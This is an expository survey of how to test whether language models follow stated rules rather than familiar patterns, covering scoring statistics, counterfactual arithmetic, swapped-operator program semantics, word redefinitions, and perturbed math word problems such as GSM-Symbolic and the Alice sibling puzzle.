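If reliability means being right every time, the matching measure is all-trials-correct scoring. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten independent trials right with probability 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. The usual name is pass^k, from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. *WRIT* (2026), a study of training data for such agents, estimates it for each task from n trials with c successes:

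pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With 9 successes in 10 trials, pass^2 is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. Pass@k requires only one success in k trials, so pass@2 would be 100% for the same results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas assume interchangeable trials, so one trial must not leave anything behind that affects the next.

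Two models with the same average accuracy can get very different all-correct scores. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question scores about 35% over ten trials, while one that always gets nine questions in ten right and always fails the tenth scores 90%. Li and colleagues prefer per-trial accuracy for their main results because the all-correct score reflects the stability of sampling as well as reasoning. That is a good reason to report both, but the instability also affects users who get one answer at a time.

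The grader can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the unstated requirement as a grading note and had it judge both versions of each question. In the version where the requirement did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings.

### Controls

A comprehension check shows whether the model understood the new rule. For base 9, Wu and colleagues asked the model for the whole number after a given one. After 28 comes 30, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10. If a model passes the check but gets the sums wrong, it probably understood the rule but could not apply it consistently. The check can also be difficult, as in a variant of Python that counts list positions from 1, where even the simplest check required the model to work out what a line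 of code does.

The hardest part of designing such a test is making the altered task as difficult as the original. Base 11 needs one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. A test can work around this by using several altered versions in which the harder ones are not always the rarer ones. Base 16 needs six more digit symbols than base 10, but programmers use it often. The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which difficulty alone does not predict.

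An audit for ambiguity checks that each question has only one defensible answer. If a word problem about a baker's 40 rolls adds that 5 came out small, then asks how many the baker can sell, a model that subtracts 5 may be reading the problem sensibly rather than reciting a pattern. For CORE-100, five people judged each version, at least four had to agree on the answer, and two auditors checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Ran and colleagues reviewed their traps by hand but also required a leading model to solve each one. This helps show that the traps are fair, but it removes those that leading models find hardest, so Ran and colleagues treat the small gap they found for the strongest models as a lower bound.

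Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, can by itself create a gap in scores between two versions of a test. A common word may be a single token while a nonsense word of the same length is four, and a rare symbol can be split into several. Testers can count the tokens in both versions, or put spaces between letters so that both split the same way.

Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for lucky guesses:

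corrected score = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. A score of 70% becomes 60% with four options and 40% with two. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't have the answer, but a model with a shortcut doesn't guess evenly. For example, BERT's 4% on one part of HANS becomes −92%.

Testing people on the same puzzles helps to show whether the altered versions are harder in general. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people and three GPT models on puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. In the altered versions, the prompt gives a reordered alphabet or a list of unfamiliar symbols. People stayed accurate on the altered versions of simple puzzles, but the models did not. Both did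 poorly on complex puzzles even with the normal alphabet, so those puzzles are little help in judging the effect of familiarity.

Confidence intervals have to account for questions that share a template. If 100 templates with ten sets of numbers each give 1,000 questions, and a model scores 80%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But if the model gets either all ten versions of a template right or all ten wrong, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 points. In practice, the standard error is between these two values. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on real benchmarks.

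Pairing can narrow the interval. Testers calculate the gap separately for each template and base the interval on how much those gaps vary, which removes the variation that comes from some templates being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

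### What a gap shows

A gap can mean that the model relies on a pattern, but it can also mean that the altered question is harder or less clear. Researchers disagreed about which explanation fit the alphabet puzzles. After Lewis and Mitchell reported a similar gap in an earlier paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a reordered alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position by counting, which language models do badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to find the positions, and significantly worse when it could not.

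This is a reasonable objection, but the experiment changed more than the counting. With code, GPT-4 usually wrote out a long chain of thought, while the prompt without code allowed only the answer. That difference may explain part of the improvement. The counting explanation also leaves a role for familiarity, because a model that has memorized the normal alphabet doesn't need to count. The gap is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 did better because the alphabet was familiar, but poor evidence that it could not see the analogy.

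Several kinds of evidence together can narrow down the cause of a gap:

| Evidence | Model follows the pattern | Altered version is harder | Altered version is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Mostly the shortcut answer | More varied | Mostly another defensible reading |
| People's results | Little or no gap | A similar gap | Disagreement about the answer |
| Same rule, unfamiliar symbols | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy stays low |
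| Clearer wording | Little change | Little change | Accuracy recovers |

No row in the table is decisive. The shortcut answer may be a defensible reading of an unclear question, so a high share of shortcut answers means little unless the questions have been checked for ambiguity. Difficulty can also produce shortcut answers. By the Bayesian argument, a model that can barely do the altered task will fall back on its prior, so difficulty and reliance on a learned pattern may operate together. People may also find different things hard than models do, as the counting example shows.

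A low score is even harder to interpret without a default condition. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on a scrambled alphabet only. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% on the version with adjacent letters, so it could have scored at most 0.8 points higher with the normal alphabet. GLM-5.3 scored 58.7%, but we can't tell whether it relied on the normal alphabet or has trouble with such puzzles in any alphabet.

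### When there is no gap

Familiarity can give a model a small advantage even when a test finds a gap near zero. Ran and colleagues found no significant gap between scores on their original problems and on versions with new numbers, for any of 16 model configurations. They call this a bounded null because the typical margin of error was 2 points either way, so the test could have missed a smaller advantage. An average can also hide individual leaked problems. They identified 12 by looking for wrong answers to the new versions that matched the original problem's answer.

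Changing the numbers in a problem also leaves the method unchanged, so a model that has memorised how to solve that type of problem, but not the answer, should do equally well on both versions. The traps changed which method was right, and even the strongest configurations sometimes failed on them. A null result therefore applies only to the regularity that the test broke.

The altered condition may also be familiar to the model. Wu and colleagues note that nobody can be sure how often it appeared in training, and that some changes are easy to undo. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model could in effect swap the word back and reuse what it had memorised. The scrambled alphabet that Long and colleagues used had been public for over two years, which may partly explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score. More generally, Gardner and colleagues note that their sets can show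 that a model fails but cannot confirm that it succeeds, because no one can test every nearby input.

Researchers can make a null result informative by deciding in advance the largest gap they would treat as negligible. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured gap is 1 point. With a margin of error of 1.5, the gap falls within the limit, but with a margin of 4 it could be as large as 5, even though it doesn't differ significantly from zero in either case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, called equivalence testing, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The earlier method it adapts also included cases with a known effect, which can confirm that a test can detect one.

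## Familiar symbols and rules given new meanings

The base-9 sums belong to a set of eleven tasks in which Wu and colleagues changed one background rule at a time. They ran the tests in 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

One of the sums, 27 + 62, equals 100 in base 9. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives another 0 and another 1 to carry. The habitual answer, 89, isn't a valid number in base 9, because that base has no digit 9.

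### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

The table gives GPT-4's scores on seven of the tasks when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its scores on the comprehension check, a simpler question about the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting the output of Python code | List positions count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
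| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects in a room | The compass directions turn by 90 degrees | 98% | 24% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one of the four attributes is inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
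| Naming a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64% | 45% | 94% |

In the chess test, GPT-4 always named the new squares of the knights and bishops correctly, but it did barely better than chance at judging four-move openings with the pieces in those positions.

The logic task shows the effect of a prior even without an altered condition. Wu and colleagues asked the models which of the original premises and conclusions were true in the real world, then compared those answers with which logic questions the models got right. All four models did better when more of the premises were true, and when a conclusion that followed was also true in reality, though neither should affect a judgment of whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

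Some altered rules caused little trouble. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the normal directions (84%). Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some programming libraries draw with the vertical axis pointing down, so the model had already seen the swapped layout in training.

### Why default and altered scores rise together

On most tasks, the models that did best under the default rules also did best under the altered ones. GPT-4's accuracy also fell under both sets of rules when Wu and colleagues made addition harder. As the numbers went from two to three to four digits, its accuracy fell from 98% to 87% to 83% in base 10, and from 39% to 32% to 15% in base 9. In base 11, it fell from 57% with two digits to 9% with four.

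Wu and colleagues conclude from this that results on ordinary tests still give some indication of how well a model will handle a changed rule, and that one model can both reason and recite to some degree. They also interpret the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation.

GPT-4 must have used a procedure for adding rather than memorising individual sums. It got 83% of four-digit sums right, and there are 81 million ways to pair four-digit numbers, compared with only 8,100 for two-digit numbers. But the procedure worked much better in base 10 than in other bases.

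Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums from 60% to nearly 100% in base 8, from 39% to 88% in base 9 and from 57% to 87% in base 11. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap with base 10 remained and that further examples helped less and less. But the rise of almost 50 points in base 9, without any retraining, suggests that GPT-4 already had most of the ability it needed and had not been using it.

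Wu and colleagues call their altered tasks "counterfactual", but *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) disputes the term. Switching from base 10 to base 9 only requires applying a stated rule, whereas a true counterfactual question ("what would have happened if...") also requires inferring hidden facts from what did happen. The objection is sound, so these tasks are a poor test of causal reasoning, though still a good test of whether a model follows a rule it has just read.

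The gap between base 10 and other bases on simple problems had probably closed by 2024. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a small test of non-decimal bases in which GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, solved every problem.

### Running programs under supplied rules

Running a program can mean using changed rules dozens of times, with each result feeding into the next, while adding two numbers uses the changed rule only once or twice. Thimmaiah and colleagues built PLSemanticsBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to test whether models can do this. The model receives a program, the complete rules of the programming language and one solved example, and must give the final value of every variable.

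The language is a cut-down version of C with whole numbers, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else branches and loops. Its rules form a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each piece of a program does. Under the rule for addition, for instance, if v3 = v1 + v2, then the expression "v1 + v2" turns into v3. The first plus sign is the mathematical operation, and the second is a symbol in the program's text. Replacing the first with a minus sign makes a plus sign in a program subtract, while the program's text stays the same.

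Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. Small-step semantics breaks a program's run into the smallest possible steps, so separate rules work out the left and right sides of a sum before another rule adds them. The K framework uses fewer, coarser rules.

Each notation comes in three versions:

- The standard rules give every symbol its usual meaning.
- The swapped rules exchange the meanings of paired operators. Plus trades places with minus, times with divide, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or".
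- The unfamiliar version keeps the usual operations but writes all operators and keywords in letters of the Caucasian Albanian script.

If a variable i starts at 1 and a loop repeats "i = i + 1" as long as "i <= 3", i ends at 4 under the standard rules. Under the swapped rules, "+" means subtraction and "<=" means "greater than or equal to". Since 1 is not at least 3, the loop never starts and i stays at 1. A model that applied the new meaning of "+" but not that of "<=" would get the answer wrong, because its loop would count down forever.

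Before the main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation. The models had to match formal rules to plain English descriptions, and descriptions to rules, choosing from five options each time. Most scored close to 100% in all three versions, so failure to read the rules can't explain much of the results of the main test.

### Contradicting a prior and removing one

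The swapped rules contradict what the model learned about "+" in training. With an unfamiliar letter there is nothing to contradict, because the prompt is the only source for its meaning. (Labels in a prompt's examples can contradict a prior in the same way, and puzzles that disguise a real language are an attempt to remove one.)

A model that can't apply supplied rules should fail on both versions, while a model that can apply them but reverts to the old meanings should do badly mainly on the swapped version.

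The comparison slightly disadvantages the unfamiliar version, because its rare letters each split into several tokens. The median short program was 142 tokens long in this version and 81 in the others. If models still do better on it, the effect of the conflict is probably larger than the difference in scores.

The table shows how often models got every final value right on 162 programs that people adapted from coding exercises. The median program was 19 lines long. Each cell gives the scores for standard, swapped and unfamiliar symbols.

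| Model | K framework | Small-step semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 29 / 4 / 12% | 25 / 5 / 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 75 / 3 / 56% | 77 / 2 / 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93 / 21 / 72% | 95 / 3 / 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 71 / 82% | 98 / 7 / 86% |
| o3-mini | 100 / 41 / 84% | 100 / 63 / 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 79 / 94% | 100 / 79 / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 97 / 94% | 99 / 98 / 100% |

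Swapped symbols hurt performance more than unfamiliar ones for every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro, often by a wide margin. The distilled Qwen model ran 77% of the programs correctly from unfamiliar small-step rules, so it could look up a rule and apply it. It ran only 3% correctly with swapped operators, most likely because it kept using their ordinary meanings.

Chain of thought produced the same split in the ordinary models. In the K framework, it raised Llama's score by 46 points with standard rules and by 44 with unfamiliar symbols, but didn't help with swapped ones. Working step by step evidently helped Llama apply rules from the prompt when the symbols had no conflicting meaning. With swapped symbols, it probably added every time it wrote "x + y", so more steps gave it more chances to revert to the old meaning.

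Not all models are affected this much. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points from the swap on short programs, and in the K framework it did slightly better with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones.

The notation made a surprising difference. On the same programs with the same swapped operators, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, scored 71% in the K framework and 7% in small-step semantics. o3-mini did better in small-step semantics, scoring 63% compared with 41% in the K framework. No obvious explanation fits both results. A single score under swapped rules should not be used to measure how strongly a model relies on its prior, because the way the rules are written can affect the score as much.

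*Code over Words* (2026) found a similar effect in games whose rules defy common sense. When the rules were in plain language, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 followed them less reliably than the 8-billion version did. When the same rules were written as variable assignments in code, the larger model followed them much better. *Code over Words* concludes that ordinary words evoke their usual associations, while code mostly does not. But using code did not prevent the problem in PLSemanticsBench, presumably because "+" has as strong an association in code as "rock" or "water" has in English.

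### Choosing rules and writing out every step

Two further tasks test the steps within a program's run. In one, the model must list, in order, the rules that apply to short programs whose variables don't change until the last step. In the K framework, o3-mini fell from 93% with standard rules to 65% with swapped ones, GPT-5-mini from 92% to 83%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 99% to 98%. Swapping can therefore cause errors even when the model has almost no variable changes to track.

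The other task requires a complete record of the run, including every rule used and every intermediate value. Seven of the eleven models never produced a completely correct record. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 32% under standard small-step rules and 35% under swapped ones. Even the best model failed about two-thirds of the time under standard rules because it had trouble keeping long, exact records, so this task provides little evidence about priors.

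### Longer programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used two sets of longer programs. A language model produced the first set (median length 106 lines) by translating solutions to competitive programming problems into the small language. A fuzzer, which generates random but valid programs, produced the second set (median length 794 lines), with branches and loops nested up to several levels deep.

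On the translated programs in the K framework, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% with standard rules and 85% with swapped ones. On the fuzzer's programs, its score fell from 69% to 26%. Swapping the rules lowered its score by 3 points on the short programs, 9 on the translated ones and 43 on the fuzzer's.

A regression analysis by Thimmaiah and colleagues links errors on the longer programs to the programs' size and to how data flows through them. They take this to mean that models struggle mainly with long runs and with keeping track of every variable. But run length probably doesn't explain much of the drop from the translated to the random programs, because both run for about the same number of steps (medians of 180 and 190). The random programs have far more text, deeper nesting and many more values that depend on earlier ones.

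At this size, unfamiliar symbols also caused large losses. On the fuzzer's programs in the K framework, GPT-5-mini scored 51% with standard rules, 23% with unfamiliar symbols and 14% with swapped ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done slightly better with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones on the short programs, but here it scored only 26% with swapped symbols, against 49% with unfamiliar ones. It seems that models struggle with any departure from normal code in a large enough program, and that a conflict with learned meanings can add to the difficulty, even for a model that hardly showed this effect on short programs.

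Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean and that following supplied rules is a largely unsolved problem. The first claim is well supported, but whether the second holds depends on the program. The best model had nearly solved the problem for a 19-line program but failed on about three in four of the random programs. Real code falls somewhere in between. Languages such as Python and C++ let programmers redefine "+" for their own data types, but few people would redefine it as subtraction, and almost nobody would reverse every comparison at once.

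*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests whether the earlier tasks were simply too laborious. The model only has to decide whether a program runs or stops with an error, and to name the rule behind any error. The task still tests rule-following, because under swapped rules "x / 0" is a harmless multiplication, while "x * 0" is a division by zero and stops the program. Each unfamiliar symbol was also a single token this time. The open-source models in the study still did especially badly with both swapped and unfamiliar symbols, so neither long answers nor symbols split into several tokens can fully explain the earlier results.

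Researchers now also use this method in tests with other aims. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) uses unusual operator symbols and inverted conditions in loops and branches as a precaution, so that models have to rely on the supplied definition of the language when asked about a program.

### Newer models

The strongest models tested in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025, so the best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from a simpler test. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three models 1,244 human-written questions that each state a new meaning for a word or symbol. The questions came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives the example of a question that sets π to 462.

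OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions, all but two or three. GPT-5.6 Terra followed it on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, both OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the instruction had overridden their default interpretation.

The best models have nearly closed the gap on short questions with a single redefinition, though a cheaper model from the same autumn had not. The questions have been public since 2023, so the newest models may have trained on some of them. Each question also requires applying the new rule only once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on short problems had not carried over to long ones.

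*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 questions about logic and circuits. One question defines AB to mean "A or B" and asks the model to simplify AB + A'B, where the plus sign means "or" and A' means "not A". Under that definition, the expression means "A or B, or not-A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1. Under the usual meaning of AB, "A and B", the expression simplifies to B, which is the answer both GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro gave.

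Claude Haiku 4.5 got that one right but failed another, which described a NAND gate as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, and Claude rejected it in favour of the standard NAND definition. Thota and colleagues count this as an error, although it would be reasonable to take the description for a misprint. Only seven of the questions redefine something, and each model answered them once and failed one or two. The results show that strong models still made such errors at the start of 2026, but not how often.

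Even when a model accepts a redefinition, the new meaning may not last. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the open model Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 word pairs. For example, a model told to read "letter" as "mouse" could complete "The cat chased the tiny gray..." with the substitute word, "letter", or the natural word, "mouse". On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the natural word from 18% to 2%. Adding one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the model prefer "mouse" again.

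That reversal may not be a mistake. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid the word "mouse", and a sentence that uses "mouse" normally is some evidence that the word is still available. The clearer lesson for people who write prompts is that a later example that ignores a stated definition can override it.

### When the definition is elsewhere

Contracts and manuals often redefine ordinary words, usually with a single definition that applies throughout the document. Wu and Xiao give the example of a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Given that clause alone, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the requirement covered a similar name outside the list. It answered correctly when also given the definition.

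Researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked models multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 37% of questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new meaning, 13% when it was an invented word and 4% when it was a word with its usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rates were 44%, 25% and 15%, respectively.

A model can't follow a definition it hasn't seen, so these errors are not failures to follow the input. But they show the same contrast between contradicting a prior and removing it, in a very different setting. Invented words are rarer than common ones but caused far fewer errors, because nothing in training suggests a wrong meaning for them. The errors were also hard to detect by repeating the question. When DeepSeek V4 Flash got a question wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts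 41% of the time.

Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. It helped less in real contracts, where GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 79% to 84% on a set weighted toward hard questions. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which a language model drafted. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two checking models had disagreed about the key, and found 14 to be invalid or poorly supported by the source.

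### Invented languages

These tests all measure how often models fail. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) ask whether models ever succeed at following a rule that goes against familiar patterns. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, and many people now use it to mean that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues test a strong version of that claim.

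The prompts describe fictional languages in plain English and ask the model to write or translate in them. The languages combine features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so text that follows the rules looks improbable by the standards of ordinary writing. No prompt includes an example of the language, so the model has none to copy.

The first results cover three families of rules. The first family separates mentioning a feature from instructing the model to use it, because merely mentioning something can make it more likely to appear in the output. The second requires the model to disregard the usual relationships of meaning between words. The third requires translations that keep the relationships within a sentence but change its form completely, and these translations have an answer key.

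The five models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama trained only to predict text, and Qwen with its thinking mode on and off, counted as two. Each produced 50 outputs per rule, and nearly every rule had a prompt in three slightly different wordings. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that this kind of rule-following exists. The strong parrot claim is that models *cannot* get beyond surface patterns, so one clear exception refutes it, no matter how often models fail. They also don't need to rank the models, which they chose for variety rather than for a controlled comparison. They don't claim that the models understand language as people do, or try to identify the abstractions involved.

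The argument is valid and compatible with the results on swapped operators. A model that follows a strange rule in some of its 50 outputs can follow the rule, but it would fail any test that requires it to be right every time. Much of the evidence is also weaker than an exact translation, because it consists of outputs that shift in the direction the rule predicts.

A defender of the parrot view could reply that following instructions is itself a pattern that models learn from text. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that everything a model does is pattern matching in some sense, and that no sharp line divides surface patterns from abstract ones. But they argue that a model can't follow a sufficiently new instruction without somehow representing what the instruction means. That is enough to answer the strong claim that models use only patterns among the words themselves. A weaker claim is that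 models can follow such rules but usually fall back on familiar patterns. Only error rates can settle that, because one success doesn't show how often models succeed.

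## Renamed, renumbered and reordered problems

Swapped operators and invented languages give a model new rules to follow. A milder test keeps the rules and changes only the names, numbers, spelling or order in a problem. The same steps solve both versions, so a model that follows them should do about equally well on each.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems from 2021, became so popular as a test that its questions may well have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates that can generate new versions.

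One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31 (10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50). A template replaces the names and numbers in such a question with variables. It also sets a range of values for each variable and any conditions, such as divisibility, needed to make the answer a whole number. A program then picks values and calculates the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and read ten from each template to check them.

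Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did somewhat worse on the new versions. Phi-2, a small open model, fell from 53% to 41%, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%. GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). New names alone had little effect on average scores, and most of the drop came from new numbers. The researchers suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

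Accuracy also varied among the 50 versions of the test. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, though chance alone would produce much of this gap. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the gap telling because only names and numbers differed between versions. Phi-3.5-mini's average score was 82%. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its scores will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points (√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100)), and the actual figure was 3.4. The particular numbers evidently affected whether the model solved a question, but no more than they would for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

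Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for question versions that share a template. Only eight models showed a significant change, even before correcting for testing 20 at once. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues saw no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

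These open models are all old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Changing the numbers in a problem seems to have very little effect on the models of 2026, as Ran and colleagues found with environmental science problems.

### An added clause that should not matter

The best-known part of the GSM-Symbolic study adds irrelevant clauses to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis (44 + 58 + 88), but both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

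| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause. This made little difference to some models but helped some of the weaker ones a great deal.

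The kiwi clause is ambiguous, like the remark about the baker's small rolls, because a sensible reader might leave the small kiwis out of the count. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, never released the questions with added clauses, so others can't check how many are ambiguous and have to write new ones to repeat the test.

In March 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 add a supposedly irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which gave 945 usable items. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these, and accuracy again fell steeply, by almost exactly as much as in the original study. They then had GPT-5.5 label each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and kept only the 117 items whose clauses were labeled irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero. They kept a clause saying that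 some of the boys in the question were siblings of some of the girls, for example, but removed one giving a different weight that the same bags held last season.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models can't explain the difference in results. Most of GPT-4o's original 32-point drop probably came from clauses that a reasonable reader might have used.

The replication is not conclusive. With only 117 items, it could have missed a real drop of two or three points. A model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's in ways that nobody can check. The filter was also very strict, removing 88% of the clauses even though Claude was instructed to avoid ambiguity. When Claude did the labelling instead, it kept 36%. The two models often disagreed about borderline cases, but the drop was close to zero with either set of labels.

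A filter this strict may also remove real errors. For example, it removed a clause that mentioned last month's sale price, which resembles a question that o1-preview got wrong in the original study. That question asked what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices were current, so the answer was $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to see as a reasonable reading of the question.

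Even clearly irrelevant text can mislead weaker models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 questions and used language models to check that each added sentence was irrelevant. The scores below give more weight to questions whose text changed more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
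|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |

These changes all had little effect on the two stronger models, both from 2025. Weaker models evidently differ in which changes hurt them. GPT-4o mini lost over 20 points to irrelevant or unnecessary text, while Phi-4-mini, a small open model, lost 25 points to misspellings but none to irrelevant sentences.

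### Alice's brothers and sisters

Average scores can hide large differences between versions of one question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, studied a puzzle they call Alice in Wonderland. The puzzle gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

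Researchers made four versions of a problem that differed only in the numbers, none above 7, and ran each at least 30 times with several styles of prompt. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of that generation scored below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

To find out what was going wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening and changed the final question:

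| Final question | Answer | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | Sisters + 1 | Everything below, plus the brother's point of view |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | Brothers | Basic family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Brothers + sisters | Choosing and doing a sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | Sisters + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

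Models did well on all three control questions, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. They are therefore unlikely to have had trouble reading the numbers, adding them or understanding families. The last control is especially useful because it needs the same sum as the original question. That leaves the step of seeing the family from the brother's side, which the models managed with some numbers but not others. The study doesn't explain why the numbers matter. Taking the most common of many answers would not help on the hard versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

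Success on the puzzle could also be misleading. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly every version, even with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a new puzzle that had much the same structure and included both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the model's training data, though a month left little time for that.

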